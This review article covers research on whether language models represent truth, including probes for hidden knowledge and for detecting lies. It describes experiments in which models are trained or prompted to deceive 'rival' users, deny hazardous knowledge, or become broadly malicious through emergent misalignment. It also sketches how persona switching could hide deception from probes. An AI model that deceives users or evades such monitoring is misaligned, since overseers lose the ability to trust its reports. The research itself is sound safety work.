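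Current models seem to represent truth in a partly uniform way. Poulis and colleagues found that truth became readable in early to middle layers for simple facts but much later for arithmetic, and that instructing a model to judge correctness changed the direction that represents truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports several directions that work for all the kinds of truth tested and others that work for only one.

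**Use** means that the model relies on the state as one would rely on a belief. One layer could mark every statement correctly as true or false, and a probe could read that mark perfectly on every subject, but if no later computation depended on the mark, it would have no effect on what the model did.

### Changing the state and watching the output

Training a probe finds the combination of activations that best predicts the labels, but the model's later layers may depend on a different combination. Researchers can check this by changing the activations along the probe's direction and seeing whether the output changes as expected, which is the same kind of test that turned "Austin" into "Sacramento".

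Marks and Tegmark shifted activations in this way to make models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Their direction, the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, classified new statements about as well as directions from other methods but had more effect on the output. Classification accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses a direction. One reason is that logistic regression, the common fitting method, may tilt the direction to avoid interference from another feature. The tilted direction can still separate the training statements even though it differs from the one the model uses.

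Getting a model to switch from "TRUE" to "FALSE" tests only one use of the state, and the change might affect which answer word the model chooses more than how it treats the facts. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a broader test with an imagined model that has to recommend taking an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple when it is raining. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it should stop recommending the umbrella. After a similar change to "75 is bigger than 50", it might recommend a $75 record player over a $50 one as the cheaper option. These mistakes would be good evidence that the state functions as a belief, especially if an equally large push in a random direction did not cause them.

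Researchers don't yet have a comprehensive set of such tests. It is hard to predict what a model should do with a true belief without knowing its goal, because accurate information would help it whether it was trying to inform someone or deceive them.

### Tracking truth and answering to it

On Hofweber and colleagues' view, a state could meet all four standards without being a belief, because truth might not be its standard of correctness. They also see no obvious reason why a base model should be coherent, since the text it learns to predict contradicts itself. People, by contrast, should be coherent because they learn from a world that contains no contradictions.

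Herrmann and Levinstein reply to a related argument, that models can't have beliefs because all they do is predict text. They point out that the goal of a process doesn't determine how its products achieve that goal. Evolution favours reproduction, yet people track the truth on many subjects because it helps them reproduce. This is a good reason to think that a model could track truth, but Hofweber and colleagues already accept that it might, and think belief requires a state whose function is to be true.

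They suggest that a state could acquire this function through post-training that rewards truthfulness, through a camera that connects the model to its surroundings, or through training on text that developers chose because it was true. Text that happened to be true would not be enough. Two models trained on the same text could then have identical parameters, but if developers chose the text for its truth in one case and for its style in the other, only the first model might have beliefs, and no probe could detect the difference. Experiments on activations can show whether a model tracks truth, and the working notion of belief used for models requires only that.

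### Knowledge as ranking

If a probe can read truth from activations, it may find correct answers that the model rarely gives. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set out to measure such hidden knowledge. They define knowledge of a fact by how well a scoring method ranks possible answers. For a question q, let Ω be the set of all pairs of a correct answer a and a plausible incorrect answer b, and let S be the score. Then

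K = (number of pairs in Ω with S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (number of pairs in Ω)

The full definition averages K over different wordings of the question, though the experiment used one wording per question. Knowledge is perfect when K = 1.

An example with invented scores is the question "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?", with two correct answers and three incorrect ones. There are two correct answers because George Eliot was the pen name of Mary Ann Evans.

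| Answer | Correct? | Probability that the model generates it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Eliot | Yes | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Mary Ann Evans | Yes | 0.001 | 0.60 |
| Jane Austen | No | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Charlotte Brontë | No | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Thomas Hardy | No | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the three wrong ones gives six pairs. The probability of generating each answer ranks "George Eliot" above Brontë and Hardy but below Austen, and "Mary Ann Evans" below all three, so K = 2/6, or 33%. The probe ranks both correct answers above all three wrong ones, so K = 1. If the probe had given Austen 0.70, "Mary Ann Evans" would have ranked below Austen, and K would have been 5/6, or 83%.

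An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can use its activations. Gekhman and colleagues tried three external scores:

- the probability of generating the answer
- the same probability adjusted for the answer's length
- the probability that the model, when shown the answer, judges it correct

They count a model as having hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically reliable margin. Their internal score was a linear probe.

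### What the models never generated

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on roughly 1,700 questions about whom a person married, which company made a product, which label represented a musician, and who wrote a book. They chose these topics because the answers are specific and hard to guess. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, added the reference answer if it hadn't appeared, and had another model grade the answers.

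The probe ranked answers better than any external score for every model and topic. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external score in relative terms, as in a rise from 50% to 70%. The relative gain was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Asking the model to judge an answer always gave the best external score, so the models were better at recognising correct answers than at producing them.

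One real question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a 76% probability as its answer and "Volvo" about 1%. The two correct and four incorrect candidates formed eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Gemma's probability of generating each answer ranked three of these pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly. Perfect knowledge in this sense requires only that every correct answer score higher than every incorrect one, so the probe met the standard even though it scored "Volvo" at only 0.080, just above "BMW Group" at 0.065.

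On 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. On 9% of all questions, the probe scored the reference answer, which the model had never generated, above every incorrect candidate. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which also required the model to give that answer a probability below 1%. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would appear at least once in 1,000 samples about 95% of the time, so most of these answers were probably less likely than that.

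Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2%, for the models' usual answers, to only 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers added the reference answer to the candidates wherever it was missing, so most of the possible gain depended on answers that the models almost never produced.

### Whose knowledge the probe contains

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it might add knowledge that the model lacks. This probe is unlikely to have memorised the test answers, because it had only one weight for each activation and Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from its training data. They also removed reversed facts. For example, if the test asked who someone was married to, the training data couldn't include the same question about their spouse. Halving the training data to 250 questions per topic made little difference, which also suggests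 that the probe wasn't relying on memorised facts.

They also used questions that the model usually got right, and paired its correct answer to each question with an incorrect answer to the same question. They did this because a probe trained on right answers to easy questions and wrong answers to hard ones might have learned to detect only whether the model could answer a question.

These precautions don't prevent the probe from learning what correct answers tend to look like. The correct training answers all matched a reference answer exactly, while the incorrect ones came from sampling at a temperature of 2, which makes odd wording more likely. The probe could have learned partly to prefer neat names, which would help it most on the questions where the researchers added a neatly written reference answer to the model's own attempts. This preference can't easily explain the Volvo result,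 since "BMW" is just as neat as "Volvo".

Gekhman and colleagues do not report results for a probe trained on random labels or on another model's activations. In a related test, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes on a model's own activations and on other models' activations to predict, from a question alone, whether the model would answer it correctly. The probes on other models' activations generally did about as well, partly because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. On factual questions where one model was right and the other wrong, the model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5%, but they gave none in mathematics. Some of what a probe reads about facts is therefore specific to the model, but a high score can come largely from information that other models share.

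A more direct check is to remove the knowledge from the model. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) used a probe to identify which of several candidate answers a model recognised. The probe's accuracy was 70% to 87% on questions that the model knew and 28% to 40% on questions that it didn't, compared with 25% for guessing. The small excess over guessing on unknown questions suggests how much a probe can achieve without the model's knowledge. When further training removed the knowledge from a model, the probe's reading fell to the level for unknown questions. If the probe had been supplying the answers itself, it should have kept working.

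### How much is hidden from the outputs

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested the broader claim of hidden knowledge on logic problems. They asked Qwen3 0.6B whether a conclusion followed from its premises, and it answered "YES" all 1,200 times, although half the conclusions were invalid. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

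Much of this information was already in the output. The model always scored "YES" above "NO", but the difference was usually larger for valid conclusions. Ranking the problems by that difference gave an AUROC of 0.887, and subtracting from the difference a constant fitted on other problems raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8B version of the model, the probe's AUROC advantage over this ranking shrank to 0.008.

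Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what looks like hidden knowledge of this kind results from a badly placed threshold. A badly placed threshold can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the scores, and adding the same constant to every score doesn't change their order.

Other results in the study do bear on *Inside-Out*. A probe on the 0.6B model still reached an AUROC of 0.817 when the input contained only the conclusion, so much of the signal was the conclusion's plausibility. When the invalid conclusions used the same words as the valid ones with the roles swapped, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the model had also computed something from the premises. In another task, models wrote their own conclusions, and ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well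 as the probes did. A similar check on *Inside-Out* would show how much of its gap comes from the wording of the answers.

The size of the gap also depends on the choice of external score. Villuri and colleagues found that replacing "YES" and "NO" with arbitrary letters could nearly reverse a model's ranking, with an AUROC of 0.03 in one case. The best external score in *Inside-Out* came from asking models to choose between "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect. Asking them to answer in words instead might have brought out more of what they knew and made the 40% gap smaller.

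## Separating what a model represents from the answer it is asked for

A probe can score well by tracking truth or something that usually goes with truth, such as neat wording. The prescribed answer, which is the one a task, instruction or role calls for, is especially hard to separate from truth. If a user asks an assistant whether the Earth goes round the Sun or the Sun goes round the Earth, the true answer and the prescribed answer are the same. A probe trained on thousands of such questions might still be tracking either one. The two differ only when something calls for a false answer, as when the user asks the assistant to speak as Aristotle.

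The ambiguity matters most to people who want to use probes to catch deception. If a probe trained on a model's honest answers does badly when the model deceives someone, the probe may have been tracking the answer the model was asked to give all along. The probe's failure doesn't by itself show that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

### An ally, a rival and a secret bit

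In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) devised a game that separates what a model represents from the answer it is asked for. The system prompt, which is the developer's text at the start of a conversation, gives the value of an access flag, either 0 or 1. The user claims to be the model's ally or its rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter, using a code that changes on every trial, so a probe can't do well just by predicting the next letter.

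In one pair of trials the flag is 1, and the code is K for 1 and L for 0:

| Label | What it records | An ally asks | A rival asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The value of the flag | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | The value the model should report | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed letter | The code for that value | K | L |
| Actual answer | The model's letter, converted back to a value | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

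On ally trials, the truth and the prescribed answer are always the same. If a researcher trains one probe for the truth and another for the prescribed answer using only these trials, both use the same activations and labels, so the two probes will be identical.

On rival trials the two labels are always opposite. Let s₁ be the probe's score on a random rival trial where the flag is 1, and s₀ its score on a random rival trial where the flag is 0. The AUROC for truth is the chance that s₁ is higher, with ties counting as half:

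A(truth) = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

The prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the flag is 0, so a good probe for the prescribed answer should make s₀ higher:

A(prescribed) = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½ P(s₀ = s₁)

The two lines together count every outcome exactly once, so A(truth) + A(prescribed) = 1. If an ally-fitted probe scores 0.1 for truth on rival trials, it must score 0.9 for the prescribed answer.

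Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards for true answers to allies and false answers to rivals, until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. In the final layer, a probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 in all three runs. The activations therefore still contained the value of the flag, although a researcher with only the ally-fitted probe might have concluded that it was gone.

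The 0.006 means that the probe put the rival trials in almost perfectly the wrong order, whereas missing information would give about 0.5. Reversing the probe would correct that order but spoil its performance on ally trials, while the mixed probe had to fit both kinds of trial. Jayabahu did not keep the scores that would show how well the mixed probe ranked new ally trials. The mixed probe also had the advantage of labelled rival trials and about twice as many examples. The experiment therefore shows that a probe could recover the value, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

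An ally-fitted probe sometimes tracks the truth on rival trials rather than the prescribed answer. In several models it ranked rival trials perfectly by truth in earlier layers and reversed the ranking only in later ones, as one might expect if the later layers were preparing the answer. Two other models had learned to always give rivals the same value, whatever the flag was, and their ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth in the final layer. The proof shows that a probe can't predict both labels well on rival trials, but not which one it will track.

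### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers who compare several models or prompts often fit a new probe for each. Jayabahu tested this practice with Llama 3.1 8B, which received no reward training and deceived rivals because its system prompt told it to. That instruction had 15 versions. Jayabahu fitted a probe on ally trials under one version, froze it, and compared it with new probes fitted on ally trials under each of the other 14.

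The refitted probes' scores for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe's ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. Under the instruction with the largest gap, both probes classified every new ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. The model and its activations were identical, so the difference came entirely from the probes. The refitted probes' low scores therefore do not show that some instructions inverted the model's representation of truth. A perfect result on truthful cases is also weak evidence of how a probe will perform when the prescribed answer is false.

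Freezing a probe isn't always the better choice. When Jayabahu applied a probe fitted on one version of the game to a harder version, its score fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the harder version reached 1.000. Refitting can find information that has moved to another direction, which a frozen probe can miss, but it can also pick up a different property.

### What recovering the bit leaves open

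The prompt contains the flag's value, so even a perfect probe may only be reading a copy of the input. In the harder version of the game, the model has to work the value out. For example, the prompt gives queue P 74 items and queue Q 21, and the flag is 1 if P holds fewer. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the mixed probe did no better than chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers. When the prompt gave the value outright, a mixed probe could read it by layer 4. The delay suggests that the model computed the value. But none of the models that had to infer the value deceived rivals reliably, so the contrast between 0.006 and 1.000 holds only where copying was possible.

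Being able to read a value from a model's activations also doesn't show that the model uses it. Jayabahu pushed the reward-trained Gemma's activations along the mixed probe's direction, and at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful. In a version of the model that only had instructions to deceive, the ally-fitted direction affected the answers more than the mixed one did, although the mixed one tracked the truth more accurately. Marks and Tegmark's directions showed a similar mismatch between accuracy and effect. These experiments can't settle whether the model uses the value, because Jayabahu applied the same push on every trial, which might favour one answer regardless of the flag.

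Saying that the model believed anything about the flag would require further evidence from several different tasks, and this game is one task with a one-letter answer. Mixed fitting also needs labelled examples of deception, which nobody has for a model they haven't yet caught deceiving.

### From one kind of lie to another

Real deception varies much more than this game does. Liars' Bench, released by Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues in 2025, contains 72,863 lies and honest responses produced by four open-weight models. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the benchmark defines a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, and defines the model's belief as what it consistently states when nothing pressures it to lie. This avoids counting ignorance as deception, but it makes the model's unpressured answers the standard for its beliefs.

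Probes trained on one kind of lie often fail on another. Al Zami and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B and found an average AUROC of 0.983 on the dataset each probe was trained on and 0.732 on the others. In the hardest dataset, the model is asked whether it knows some hazardous fact, and the lies are mostly denials of knowledge it has shown elsewhere.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained five probe designs on more direct lies, such as fabrications, and tested them on these denials in a Mistral model. The AUROCs were between 0.12 and 0.19, far below chance. A probe trained on half of the denial dataset scored about 0.95 on the other half, though it used activations from a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive. Mixing fabrications, omissions and exaggerations in the training data didn't solve the problem, and the full mixture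 was not the best choice on any of the four test sets.

Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a false denial in the opposite way to a fabrication. The wording of the answers might be a simpler explanation. In the Llama version of the dataset, 125 of the 139 lies deny having the knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A probe that had learned to associate lying with confident claims would therefore rank the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies, without detecting anything about honesty. The ally-fitted probe failed in a similar way, because two properties that occurred together in training did not in the test. Jayabahu doesn't claim that this explains the failures in other studies.

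Al Zami and colleagues held the wording fixed by comparing only responses that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. They first tried directions they had built by having the model play honest and deceptive characters. The best of the three main ones scored 0.721, within the range of random directions, which scored up to 0.733.

They then built a direction from what the model knew, using 60 questions that it could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded private details of real places. They put the same scripted denial after each question. The direction, which was the difference between the two groups' average activations, scored 0.793 on the identically worded denials from Llama and 0.840 on those from Mistral. It narrowly beat random directions on Qwen but did not beat them on Gemma, which had only 34 lies.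 The lies and the honest denials were replies to different questions, so some of the successes may reflect the questions rather than the model's knowledge. Still, this is a better test of what the model represents than one in which most of the lies contain the same few words.

### Characters that have beliefs

Many users ask a chatbot to play a part, but Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that it is always playing one. They say it is "role-play all the way down", with no authentic voice underneath the network's characters. They therefore think a chatbot can't literally believe a falsehood or intend to deceive, but can play a character who does.

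They use this idea to distinguish several kinds of false answer. A model that is making things up will give very different answers if the user regenerates the response. A model trained before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup may name France as the champions every time, because it is playing a knowledgeable person, who would have given that answer after 2018. A model playing a dishonest car dealer may also be consistent with any one buyer. But it will misstate the car's age to a buyer who knows its mileage, and its mileage to a buyer who knows its age, so comparing the conversations exposes the deception.

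These checks need only a model's outputs, so they are useful for commercial models. But they can't distinguish a role's false belief from a mistake in the network's own information. A model playing Aristotle would tell every user, every time, that the Sun goes round the Earth, just as the outdated model names France. Asking again outside the role helps, but if every answer comes from some character, the second answer does too.

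Marks and colleagues compare the network to an author. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the line alone doesn't show whether the author made the mistake deliberately. The equivalent question for a language model is whether its characters draw on a shared record of what is true, which stays the same when a character contradicts it. Shanahan and colleagues don't address this question because they propose a way of describing behaviour and take no position on how the network represents its characters.

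### Fifteen people from the past

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for such a record. They used 15 historical personas: ten real people, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they had Claude write 120 statements that are false today but that the person would have believed. Darwin's include "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves." Another 120 statements on similar topics are false today and would have seemed false to the person too. Since all the statements are false, a difference between the two sets should reflect what the persona would endorse.

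The researchers changed the models in five ways:

- **System prompt.** A description of the person's identity, period, style and knowledge.
- **Examples in the prompt.** Up to 32 questions and answers that give facts about the person's life, in the first person and without the name.
- **Fine-tuning on in-character answers.** Further training on 300 answers that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote in the person's voice.
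- **Character training.** A longer process that starts from a short statement of the character's voice and worldview. Another model writes answers that fit it, training makes the model prefer these to its own out-of-character answers, and it then learns from descriptions that the character gives of itself.
- **Emergent misalignment.** Training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, here harmful medical advice, which makes a model malicious on unrelated subjects as well. This involves no historical persona and serves as a comparison.

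Llama 3.3 70B mostly adopted the personas. When researchers asked for its name, birthplace and occupation, it answered in character every time with the system prompt, 98% of the time after fine-tuning on in-character answers, and about half the time with 32 examples in the prompt.

To measure what the models represented as true, Sturgeon and colleagues trained probes on 800 true and 800 false statements unrelated to the personas. They scaled the probe readings so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also ran two behavioural tests. In one, they put a false claim into the model's earlier reply, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and had another model judge whether it stood by the claim. In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it.

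The table gives the results for the three kinds of training on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Shift in the probe's reading | Claims defended | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After being fine-tuned on in-character answers, the model spoke fluently as Darwin but rarely stood by his mistakes. It defended 65% of the true claims that the persona would have accepted, so it wasn't giving way to every challenge. It often withdrew a claim while staying in character. The old beliefs had a reading of 0.43, up from about 0.38 before training, while truths that the person would have accepted had a reading of 0.86.

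As in the ally trials, the probe might have been tracking the prescribed answer, because it learned from statements where the truth and an ordinary assistant's answer coincide. If it had been tracking whatever the current character would endorse, its scores for Darwin's false beliefs should have moved close to 1 when the model played Darwin, but they barely moved. A separate probe could distinguish what the person would have believed from what he would have rejected with 95% accuracy, but its direction was almost unrelated to the truth direction. The model apparently represented both what Darwin would say and something much closer to modern opinion.

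The role had some effect. A persona prompt lowered the probe's readings for every kind of statement, including true ones, but lowered them least for false claims that the person would have believed. With the system prompt, this difference appeared for all 15 personas. Part of it may come from the setting, because on Llama, life stories from the wrong personas produced a smaller version of it, and even neutral encyclopedia facts produced some of it. The starting reading of about 0.38 also calls for caution. The probe already scored old scientific theories as less false than ordinary errors, perhaps because it responds partly to how plausible a statement sounds.

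The probe figures in the table are also not strictly comparable. The 0.05 is the rise in the old beliefs. The 0.12, from elsewhere in the study, is their rise relative to the claims that the person would have rejected, measured at an earlier layer. On that relative measure at the later layer, character training scores 0.20 and fine-tuning on in-character answers scores −0.03, so the order stays the same. The two figures for emergent misalignment come from different sets of statements. The 0.28 comes from statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, while the 56% covers 390 statements of 13 kinds, most of them about other things.

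### Why the probe and the behaviour disagree

Character training changed the model's beliefs at least as much as emergent misalignment did when measured by behaviour, but less than half as much when measured by the probe. One possible reason is that the behavioural tests measure both what the model treats as true and how well it stays in character.

Character training rewards this. It teaches the model to prefer the character's answers to its own out-of-character ones, and giving up a Victorian theory because "many experts disagree" is typical of an assistant. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the character-trained model defended only 13.5% of the false claims that its character would have rejected, so it had not become stubborn about everything, but a good actor would be selective in the same way. An actor playing Darwin who didn't believe in the aether would still defend it, work out what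 follows from it if asked, and refuse to defend nonsense.

The emergent misalignment results also show that a high rate of defence can be misleading. Those models defended every kind of false claim at high rates, including plain factual errors such as placing Paris in Germany, yet on Llama the probe's reading for such errors rose by only 0.01. Sturgeon and colleagues interpret the defence rates as a general rigidity about whatever the model has already stated. The character-trained models may share some of this rigidity, though the 13.5% figure limits how much it can explain.

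The probe could be wrong instead. Character training changed the direction that best separates true from false statements far more than fine-tuning on in-character answers did, so the result depends on the probe. On Llama's later layer, the relative rise in the character's false beliefs was 0.20 with a probe retrained on the new model, 0.04 with the original probe, and 0.39 with a probe that kept the original direction but reset the scale to fit the new model. Jayabahu's frozen and refitted probes disagreed in the same way, but the character-training experiment has no flag in the prompt to show which probe is right.

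Some of the change seems to be real. Sturgeon and colleagues removed from the activations the direction that separates what the person would have believed from what he would have rejected. On Llama, 61% of the relative rise remained, so the retrained probe was not just detecting the character's opinions. The character-trained model was also 37.5 percentage points more likely than the original model to deny modern facts that its character would have rejected. Character training most likely shifted the model's own representation of truth somewhat and its tendency to stay in character much more.

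For single statements, the two measures agree a little. After fine-tuning on in-character answers, the model defended about 7% of claims whose probe reading was one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above. The correlation was only 0.21, though it was positive for 14 of the 15 personas. The probe therefore captures something that affects behaviour, but it would be a poor predictor of whether the model will defend a particular claim.

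A more direct test would be to remove the persona's system prompt and ask the model for help with a physics exercise on light. Sturgeon and colleagues kept that prompt in place when they evaluated the fine-tuned and character-trained models, so the models were still instructed to answer as the character. Without the prompt, a model that had only been playing the character should no longer rely on the aether, so one that still did would have adopted the character's belief.

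### Whether the assistant is one more character

The statements that the probe classifies as true might only be the ones a character believes. If the assistant is also a character, as Marks and colleagues propose in their persona selection model, then the experiment with Darwin compared one character with another.

The assistant is like the Darwin persona in that its role prescribes its answers, including the true ones. Shanahan and colleagues point out that when a model plays a knowledgeable assistant and a user asks for the capital of France, answering "Paris" is the best way to stay in character. Almost every ordinary conversation with a chatbot therefore resembles an ally trial, and a long record of correct answers doesn't show what the model would output if its role called for something else.

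But the assistant is also much more deeply part of the network than a character such as Darwin who exists only in a system prompt and disappears when the prompt is removed. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin. Heads meant the model would work out a probability with dice, a task it tends to prefer, and tails meant it would write a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the experiment, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The assistant's preferences had affected even the text of the user's message.

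This difference may help explain why emergent misalignment moved the probe much further than fine-tuning on in-character answers did. According to the persona selection model, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. Bad medical advice with no explanation suggests that the assistant is malicious or careless. When researchers trained models on insecure code but changed the prompts to ask for it, the models did not become broadly misaligned, because the request explained the behaviour. The training prompts for the historical personas likewise stated that the model was Darwin, so Darwin's answers were little evidence about the assistant. If this is right, fine-tuning on the same answers without that prompt should move the probe further. Sturgeon and colleagues similarly hypothesise that role-play selects a character the model already contains, whereas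 emergent misalignment partly changes the model's view of the world.

Marks and colleagues compare several views of the network that produces the assistant character. At one extreme, the network runs the character like a computer's operating system and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is an alien agent that plays the assistant for its own reasons. They find that when a chatbot's network continues text outside a conversation, it mostly behaves like a base model, which counts against the extreme version of the alien view. The coin experiment counts against the idea that the network still only predicts text.

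An intermediate possibility is that post-training teaches the network when to switch characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case Bob's "I don't know" would be sincere. A probe for deception might then detect none, even though the network could still name the winners when playing Alice. To find out whether that information was also present while the network played Bob, a researcher would have to search the activations for the winners rather than for deception.
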